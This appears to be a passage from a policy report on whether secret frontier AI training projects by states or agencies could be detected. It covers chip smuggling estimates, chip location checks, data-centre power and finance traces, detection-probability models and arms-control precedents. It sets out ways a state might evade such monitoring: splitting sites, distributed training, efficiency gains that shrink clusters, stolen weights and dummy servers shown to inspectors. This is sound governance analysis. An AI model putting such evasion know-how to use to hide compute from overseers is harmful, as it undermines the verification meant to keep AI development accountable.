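All of this evidence leaves out undetected breaches. Konisky and Teodoro cite a 2011 GAO audit that found US states underreporting drinking water violations, and they expect any bias in the data to understate public violations more than private ones. For the Clean Air Act, they also ran simplified models that allow for undetected violations and got similar results.

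Even a moderate difference in detection rates could hide a large difference in violations. Suppose inspectors find violations at 12 of 100 public facilities and 11 of 100 private ones. If they catch 80% of the private violators but only 50% of the public ones, the true figures are 24 and about 14, a gap of about ten percentage points rather than one.

The bias is more severe for secret programmes. Scholars can study the telephone records programme because a contractor leaked a document, and the Anthropic dispute became public because a rich company had a reason to fight. If a secret breach had a 10% chance of coming to light each year, 59% of such breaches would still be hidden after five years. The known cases prove that secret agencies sometimes break or stretch the law for years, but they can't show how often this happens, because they leave out both the hidden breaches and the agencies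 that complied.

Even so, the cases are fairly consistent. Public bodies obey most rules most of the time when an outside regulator collects measurements, as with air and water. They do worse when they supply the information themselves, and worse still when a rule obstructs their mission and secrecy protects them. Both of these last conditions would apply to training a frontier model in a classified programme. Notifying a supervisor is a small burden, so agencies would probably comply with a duty to notify more often than with a ban on a model that generals consider decisive.

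To estimate how many agency training runs go unreported, a legislature could use a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose cloud companies report 12 large runs by agencies, the agencies report 10, and 8 runs appear on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The lists together contain 14 different runs, so about one run is missing from both. The estimate would be too low if the agencies hid the same runs that the companies failed to report, and it would not cover runs in an agency's own data centre.

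## Could a hidden AI project be found in time?

Rules on frontier AI are easier to enforce if nobody can train a frontier model in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state could easily hide a frontier data centre, while Wildeford and Delaney think it could. An undeclared project is AI development that a state or agency hides from those entitled to know about it. Such a project needs chips, electricity, a building, money and staff, any of which can reveal it, but someone has to notice early enough for a response to matter.

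### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have to get restricted chips past a government that is trying to stop them, so smuggling is a good test of how easily states lose track of chips.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

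Epoch estimated the flow in two ways and combined the results. The first method starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations, left the legal supply chain. Most of these are in two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. (Megaspeed says that it complies with export law.) Epoch discounts the 300,000 total because few of the allegations have been proven in court, then scales it up to account for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by estimated sales per dealer, based on reports by journalists who contacted dealers, and gives 700,000.

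The first method's estimate depends heavily on its scaling step. Epoch assumes that outsiders have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power, with a median of 25%. If the known cases came to 300,000 H100-equivalents, the estimated total would be 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and Epoch based its median partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

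Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But his estimate builds on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

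Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but two countries' trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. According to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted under oath on 1 December 2026 that some chips had ended up in China.

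Most of these chips probably went to many different buyers, who had little need to hide them within China because selling them is legal there. The estimates show that a determined buyer could obtain enough chips for a secret frontier project before the public heard about it, though not that China has such a project. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in that case, this is about 16,000 chips. A single buyer with all of them could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months, even at the speed of 2023 hardware. The indictment became public only in 2026, but the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before then, so a government may know of a diversion well before outsiders do.

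That department's enforcement arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has limited resources. CNAS (2025) found that the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as its responsibilities grew. The administration has since requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027.

### The largest cluster that could be missing

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a rough upper bound of about a million chips on the size of a hidden cluster. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

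This bound is a weak safeguard. A million of the chips assumed earlier could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. The real danger is smaller, because the missing chips almost certainly belong to many owners in many countries. But even 1% of them could complete a run of that size in less than a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in one facility would be difficult, but they do not rule it out.

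The total number of chips is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its public data on chip ownership that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error was about as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not place.

Counting chips without known owners also misses projects that use chips with known owners. A defence ministry might declare that a cluster is for weather forecasting but train an AI model on it. To detect this, inspectors would need the workload checks discussed in connection with treaties.

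### Checking a chip's location

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. This makes it possible to check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. The chip cannot be further away than

distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2.

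If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of Singapore, so it cannot be in China.

The check can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot locate a missing chip. A reply may be slow because the chip is far away, the network is congested or the owner is deliberately delaying it.

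Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the principle on rented chips. They measured reply times between an Nvidia B200 and 169 points in a public measurement network. One point replied faster than was possible from its registered location, so they discarded it. Measurements from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An older V100 chip had fewer measurement points nearby. The measurements placed it within 270 km of its claimed location and again ruled out every false one.

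A run with only 30 landmarks went much worse. The most informative landmark showed only that the machine was within 3,168 km of it, and the test could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. A government that wanted to keep chips out of a particular country would therefore need landmarks close to where the chips are supposed to be.

These trials measured accuracy, not resistance to cheating by a state, which might try to have a machine in an approved place answer for a chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay propose to prevent this by measuring tiny timing differences inside each chip, which act as a fingerprint. In their test, the fingerprints distinguished two chips perfectly, but the chips were different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model can also be told apart.

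In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that location checks would cost less than $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Developers have already demonstrated a simple version on H100s. But the checks work only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so they would not reveal a theft during shipping. The operators of a secret facility would also have no reason to answer them. A missing response would be informative only if a registry showed which chips should be responding.

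Avellar and Grunewald would therefore combine the checks with inspections, which also have weaknesses. Prosecutors allege in the Supermicro indictment that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers in place of those they had already shipped to China. A simpler test is to ask the owner to deliver a particular chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would disrupt a data centre very little, because operators already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The embassy would still have to check that the chip was the one it had requested and not a replica.

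The Chip Security Act, an American bill from May 2025, would require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026)).

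A bill in the US Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could not use it to switch off a diverted chip. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the bill cleared the last political obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a chip to confirm that it had a valid licence before it connected.

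Nvidia has moved in the same direction without waiting for the law. It announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to provide location data for government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that Nvidia's software covered just over 100,000 processors at the time. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

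Export rules do not cover chips sold at home, so a law or treaty would have to add those chips to the registry before it could be used to find an undeclared project in the American or Chinese government.

### Power and buildings

Running 10,000 chips takes about ten megawatts, roughly what a large factory uses, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. A site with 100,000 chips usually needs a major new grid connection or its own generators.

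Outsiders can estimate the size of such sites surprisingly well. Epoch AI produces a public map of large American data centres by combining satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment with land use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Cooling equipment helps researchers estimate a site's power use because it has to remove about as much heat as the computers consume in electricity. Researchers also need to look beyond the building, since its power equipment may be elsewhere. To start powering its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI installed turbines across the border in Mississippi.

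But these companies were not trying to deceive a foreign intelligence service. They applied for permits, hired local contractors and often advertised their projects. A military base may not have to publish its permits, and a photograph of cooling equipment can't show whether the computers inside are training a model or processing satellite images. The map therefore shows that large data centres are visible, but it doesn't rule out that someone could disguise one.

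Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish what a state could detect on its own, with permission to fly over the territory, and with help from power companies. Their estimates for ordinary facilities don't apply to concealed ones. A national supervisor has an advantage over a foreign state because a legislature can order power companies to report large new connections, including those that serve government agencies. A site with its own generators would not be covered by that rule, but it would need fuel and equipment that other suppliers could report.

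Verification specialists put limited trust in satellite images. Baker and colleagues treat these images and open sources as supplements to their six main layers of verification. Scher and Thiergart would focus on the supply of chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas a state can build a data centre almost anywhere, and several small data centres may be able to work as one. Focusing on supply seems right for new chips, but for the millions already in use, searching for buildings may be the only way to find those that were never registered.

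### Money

At the earlier price of $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips costs $300 million, not including the building or electricity. Few private groups could spend that much unnoticed, but a large government could. In 1994, US senators with clearance to see the budget of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, complained that the agency had not properly told them about the headquarters it was building near Washington for more than $300 million. The complex stood beside a busy road, but the agency had folded the cost into its general budget and built it under a company's name.

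Financial records may be more useful when somebody searches them for patterns. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adapting the methods banks use against money laundering. Software would look for combinations of purchases that suggest a data centre, such as chips, cooling equipment and power supplies. The post mentions a tool that its author's acquaintances built for Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. Nobody has published a test of how many hidden sites the proposed method would find or how many innocent buyers it would flag. Secret defence purchases usually don't appear on public procurement websites.

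The customs data from Malaysia are the closest thing to a measured financial trace. They suggest a flow worth billions of dollars but do not identify any building, and Epoch published its analysis months after the trade took place.

### People and two secret weapons programmes

Staff can reveal things that photographs don't show, such as a project's purpose. US lawmakers hope to encourage such disclosures with money. In May 2026, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports. The reward would not help an engineer who reports a secret training run at an American laboratory, because that run involves no export.

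No large secret AI project has been publicly exposed, so the best evidence on how long staff keep quiet comes from weapons programmes. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material, including material at a research centre where some of the secret work took place, but found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities. The agency later began to consider a much broader range of information about each state.

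Foreign intelligence services missed most of the programme too. Iraq relied heavily on calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned, so hardly anyone was looking for them. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the main enrichment plant without knowing what it was. After its defeat, Iraq had to admit inspectors with much stronger powers. A defector described the calutrons, and satellite images showed large equipment being moved. In June 1991, after the programme had stayed hidden for about nine years, inspectors photographed the machines on trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

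The Soviet Union concealed the size of its biological weapons programme for about 16 years. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning these weapons, which provided for no inspections, and soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed them. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The size of the programme became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

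| | Iraqi nuclear programme | Soviet biological programme |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Scattered signs of suspicious purchases | The anthrax deaths of 1979 |
| Decisive evidence | A defector, satellite images and inspections after a lost war | A senior defector |
| Time hidden | About 9 years | About 16 years |

Thousands of people worked on the Iraqi programme and tens of thousands on the Soviet one. Both governments punished disloyalty severely, so these cases are a better guide to secret projects in dictatorships than in democracies. An AI project should be easier to detect in some ways, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a laboratory that grows bacteria looks much like one that makes vaccines. But inspectors may have less time to find it. While Iraq had not built a bomb after nine years, an AI project with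 enough chips may finish within a year.

### The time a project needs

On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 50,000 need about 58. Suppose that other states have a 10% chance of discovering the project in each month it runs. Their chance of finding it within *t* months is

1 − 0.9ᵗ.

If the monthly chance of discovery is 10%, a four-month project is found before it ends 34% of the time and a twelve-month project 72% of the time. The last column of the table assumes a monthly chance of 1%. If other states need three months to check the evidence and respond, they have to find a four-month project in its first month.

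| Length of project | Found before it ends | Found at least three months before it ends | Found before it ends, at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 19% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 months | 34% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 72% | 61% | 11% |
| 24 months | 92% | 89% | 21% |

The 10% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for AI. If the chance of detection were a constant 1% a month, a project would stay hidden for a little over eight years on average, which is less than either the Iraqi or the Soviet programme lasted. On that evidence, even 1% might be too optimistic. But historians remember these two cases partly because they stayed hidden so long, and both began before commercial satellites and digital trade records existed. The chance of detecting a large AI data centre today is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

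Using more chips shortens the training but makes the project easier to notice. If the chance of discovery were 10% a month for both projects, other states would find the 10,000-chip project during training 63% of the time and the 50,000-chip project only 18% of the time. The 50,000-chip project would need a monthly chance of about 41% to be found as often as the smaller one. The chance would be roughly that high if the risk of discovery grew in proportion to the number of chips, so training faster would not help a state avoid discovery in that case.

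The state also has to buy the chips and prepare the building before training starts. If this takes a year, with the same 10% chance of discovery each month, the total chance rises to about 90% for the smaller project and 77% for the larger one. Both exceed the 75% that deterrence required in one of the earlier treaty examples. Inspectors therefore have their best opportunity before training starts, when they can watch chip sales and construction. They lose this opportunity if an agency already owns a large computing centre for other work.

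### Training that leaves fewer traces

All these calculations assume that a dangerous model needs a long training run on many chips in one place. Several developments weaken that assumption.

Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so the chips do not all have to be in one data centre. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it showed only that the method worked at a small scale. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

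Splitting a secret project across many sites can make it easier to discover. If a state divides its chips among 20 sites and each has a 1% monthly chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is found is about 18% a month, compared with, say, 10% for a single large site. Splitting lowers the risk only if each small site is less than about a twentieth as likely to be found as the large one. That is possible, since a site with 500 chips draws only about half a megawatt, but each extra site also needs people who know about it and could reveal it.

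Computation has also shifted from training models to running them. Many models now give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so a state can use chips to gain capability without another large training run. A limit on training compute would not apply to this work. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, 10,000 chips running it at a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training could produce 2 million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies of the model working at 100 tokens a second each.

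A state that copies an existing model can skip most of the training. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one or two terabytes, which fit on a single portable drive. A foreign intelligence service might steal them, or a government might demand them from a company in its jurisdiction. Adapting the copy to military work usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. Keeping track of AI chips would do little to reveal the copying, so other governments would depend on the developer's security staff to notice a theft, or on someone inside the agency involved to report it.

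Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for new models as well. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is close to a threefold improvement each year, with a range from less than twofold to just over fivefold. Progress could speed up further if AI systems take over more of the research.

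If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶/*r*² FLOP two years from now. The table applies this to the chips in the earlier example.

| | Compute for the same capability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 10,000 |
| After two years at threefold | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 days | about 1,100 |
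| After two years at sixfold | about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 days | about 280 |

A cluster of 280 chips needs less than a third of a megawatt and costs about $8 million. Satellites would be unlikely to detect it, and auditors could easily overlook it in a defence budget. The calculation assumes that whoever runs the secret project knows the best methods, which companies increasingly keep secret. It also applies to a fixed level of capability. The most advanced systems will have improved in two years, so a state that wants to overtake its rivals will still need a large cluster. Compute tracking is therefore more useful for stopping a secret project from taking the lead than for permanently preventing access to a known dangerous capability.

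With a fixed compute threshold, a project could eventually reach the restricted capability without breaking the agreement. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, then after two years a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce the capability that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP was meant to control. The parties could lower the limit every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring more universities, companies and military computing centres under inspection.

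## Would rival governments accept inspection and act on a breach?

Outsiders usually need to see a rival's sales records and building sites, and sometimes walk through its data centres, to catch a secret AI project before training starts. The rival has to decide whether to let them, and if they find a breach, other governments have to decide whether to act. Arms control offers about a century of evidence on both decisions, and much of it is discouraging.

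### Access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses

Military spending took up about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. Rivals could save much of that money by agreeing to arm less, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because the inspectors would learn things that help in a war, as well as whether the state is cheating. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing such access.

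In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret while a rival watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · *S* ≥ λ*M* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *M* is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. *S* is what the two states together save by not arming or fighting, which the rival can use to reward compliance.

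With *S* = 25, *M* = 100 and *k* = 1, a state whose secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period keeps the agreement if the chance of detection is at least 29%. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the chance of detection has to be at least 70%. An AI project that may finish within months therefore needs much closer monitoring than a battleship that takes years to build. In the model, a state that succeeds also reveals its new weapon, because it can then drive a harder bargain. A state that used a secret AI model for espionage would keep it hidden, so its rival would need an even higher chance of detection.

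The agreement must also be safe for the state that admits the inspectors. The inspectors' government must not gain so much from what they learn that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Suppose it would do so if it could gain more than 20. Suppose also that the project is the faster of the two, so detection has to reach 70%. The figures in the table are invented.

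| Access | Chance of detection | Inspecting state's gain from what it learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 40% | 0 | Too little detection |
| Managed access | 80% | 15 | Both states can accept it |
| Inspections anywhere at any time | 95% | 40 | Too revealing |

Satellites and spies would have been enough for the slower project. But if managed access to the faster project gave the inspecting state a gain of 30 instead of 15, none of the three options would work, even though both states would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, states that do not face it can always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating is.

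By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear that inspections would help the United States remove him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. An AI agency could face a similar problem if the engineers who know about its training runs also work on its cyber operations, because inspecting the runs could expose the operations.

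A state may also oppose inspection to hide how weak it is. In the early 1930s, the British government opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It feared that if France learned this, it would stop believing Britain's promise of help against Germany. A government that has fallen behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason, even if it hasn't broken any rules.

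### Data centres compared with missiles and fermenters

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and they compare technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how far the technology is mixed up with other valuable work, which affects how much of that other work they will see. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies both ideas to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

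| Technology | Can outsiders distinguish the forbidden use? | How integrated is it? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in fixed silos | Easily | Little | Limits that satellites could check |
| Military aircraft between the world wars | Hardly | Closely, since factories for airliners could switch to bombers | No limits among the great powers |
| Biological weapons | Hardly, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | Closely | A ban without inspections |
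| Large AI training runs | The building easily, the work inside hardly | Closely | No limits so far |

AI's place on the first scale depends on what an agreement limits. Inspectors can count chips almost as they would count missiles, but to enforce a limit on training they have to know what the chips are doing. On the second scale, AI is close to biotechnology, because one cluster may serve paying customers, scientists, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Daley warns that an inspector at such a cluster could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

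A government could reduce the exposure by moving its secret work from the large clusters into separate buildings, but rivals would then worry about those buildings.

States have often solved this problem by opening civilian sites and keeping military ones closed. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear agreement with Iran allowed comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Access to the bases might have shown the United States what to attack. A similar AI agreement would open companies' data centres to inspection but exclude defence laboratories, which national laws already tend to exempt.

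The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would also give up different amounts of secrecy. In the Cold War, the United States favoured inspections partly because a free press and open debate already revealed much about it, while the Soviet Union resisted them. Researchers can map many American data centres from public permits and satellite images. If China is harder to observe from outside, the United States would learn more from inspections than China would, and China would have more reason to refuse.

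### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold and allow each one to be monitored. It would not cap what either side could train, so it would require less of them than most proposals do. Even so, he expects it to appeal to both governments only if neither believes that a short lead in AI could become permanent. A government that is ahead and does believe this has no reason to warn its rival about its training runs.

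Such monitoring could become harder to accept as it improves. Software that finds a forbidden training run in routine data can find other secrets there too. Regular reports on how busy a data centre is may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with its hiring and publications, they may show when its next model is due. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might extract from the stored data with better software in ten years. It therefore supplies less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Sceptics in the other country then demand more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying.

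In the invented example above, suppose that better software raises the chance of detection under managed access from 80% to 88%, but also raises the inspecting state's gain from 15 to 25. The improved monitoring then makes the agreement fail. The same software could also help satellites and spies. If it raised their chance of detecting a breach from 40% to 70%, the two states could do without inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, something like this happened in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later led to the SALT I agreement because spy satellites had improved. Daley's loop is therefore most dangerous for limits that rivals cannot check from outside, such as limits on training.

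His main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring to answer one question and letting the inspected state verify what other information left the building. Managed access serves the same purpose when people do the inspecting. For data, researchers are working on minimal disclosure methods, which reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state has complied. They have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. These early results do not show that the methods would protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

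Even an inspection method that reveals only "yes" or "no" leaks sensitive information if inspectors can ask as often as they like. If they can ask whether a training run exceeded a certain size, and choose a new size each time, ten answers are enough to place the run in one of 1,024 size ranges. An agreement would have to specify the questions inspectors may ask as well as the method.

Coe and Vaynman suggest another option, in which a third party inspects everything and reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust that party, and the UN inspections in Iraq show how hard that is. The Oxford group's proposed neutral data centre is meant to reduce the need for such trust.

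### How much verification is enough

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

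Suppose that seismographs record 70 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and that inspectors pick sites at random. They would have a 20% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and a 42% chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. Seismologists could not determine whether either chance was high enough, because that depended on how much a few secret tests would benefit the Soviet Union and how much risk the United States was willing to bear.

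In her history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher concluded that instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. Some exploit the uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and concluded that nobody could verify a ban. Supporters pointed out that digging such a cavity unnoticed would be difficult. Both sides used sound physics but made different assumptions about geology and construction.

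Gallagher regarded domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are so influential only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe, so no acceptable inspection can satisfy them. The test-ban talks fit both accounts. Soviet fear of espionage explains why Moscow wanted few inspections, but it is harder to see how four more a year could have made the difference between safety and danger.

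Negotiators of an AI agreement would likewise have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Politicians who oppose the agreement can always describe one more way to cheat, so Daley wants the two sides to test such objections before positions harden, using agreed assumptions about the cheating and disclosing who paid for the tests. If the results are sensitive, a panel both sides trust would keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions with their margins of error. Each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but opponents would find it harder to present a remote possibility as a fatal flaw.

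The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when states ban a technology without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly broke it for almost two decades. In the 1990s, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The US government argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats but would endanger defence secrets and confidential business information. According to Daley, disputes over export controls also contributed to the collapse. The convention is still in force, but no international body routinely checks whether its members comply.

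This is the most worrying precedent for AI because biotechnology, like AI, has military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart and is integrated into both sectors. A frontier training run is at least harder to hide than a small laboratory.

### How the INF Treaty made inspections acceptable

The United States and the Soviet Union overcame the trade-off in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of these missiles moved on launch vehicles, often at night, so satellites could miss them.

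In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would study its other weapons. The US government then looked more closely at what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories, including stealth technology and radar, and concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

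When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators looked for less access that would still be enough. The Americans proposed monitoring only one missile factory, where a sensor at the exit would detect any banned missile leaving without revealing the design of permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the Americans accepted the remaining risk. Soviet leaders also changed their minds. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly weaken it.

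The closest AI equivalent to the sensor would be a device that reports only whether a training run has passed the agreed limit. The Soviet decision is also relevant to how a government controls its own agencies. A defence laboratory will usually claim that inspections endanger national security, and political leaders need enough expertise of their own to judge whether that is true.

The INF negotiators had an easier task in some respects than negotiators of an AI treaty would. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so a single new one proved a breach, whereas most AI training would remain legal. Companies and hospitals also depend on AI, as they never did on intermediate-range missiles.

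### What governments accepted in 2026

None of the documents on AI that governments agreed to in the autumn of 2026 provides for inspections of this kind. The table lists the main documents.

| Step | Participants | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | Asks for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and work towards an international institution |
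| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | Talks about risks and benefits, and a way to alert each other |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Promises common evaluation methods, incident reports and ways to shut models down |
| Understanding on military AI, 19 November | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Humans stay involved in military decisions |

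The signatories of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. As of 21 September, the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, but the call remained open to others. The signatories want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They ask for mandatory testing of companies' models but do not mention armed forces' models.

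Nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026): Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not listed as signatories. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models even during training and internal use, which goes further than the EU's AI Act does for models that never reach the market. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories named verification as an urgent goal, but they did not say who would verify what, and they set no penalty for breaking a promise.

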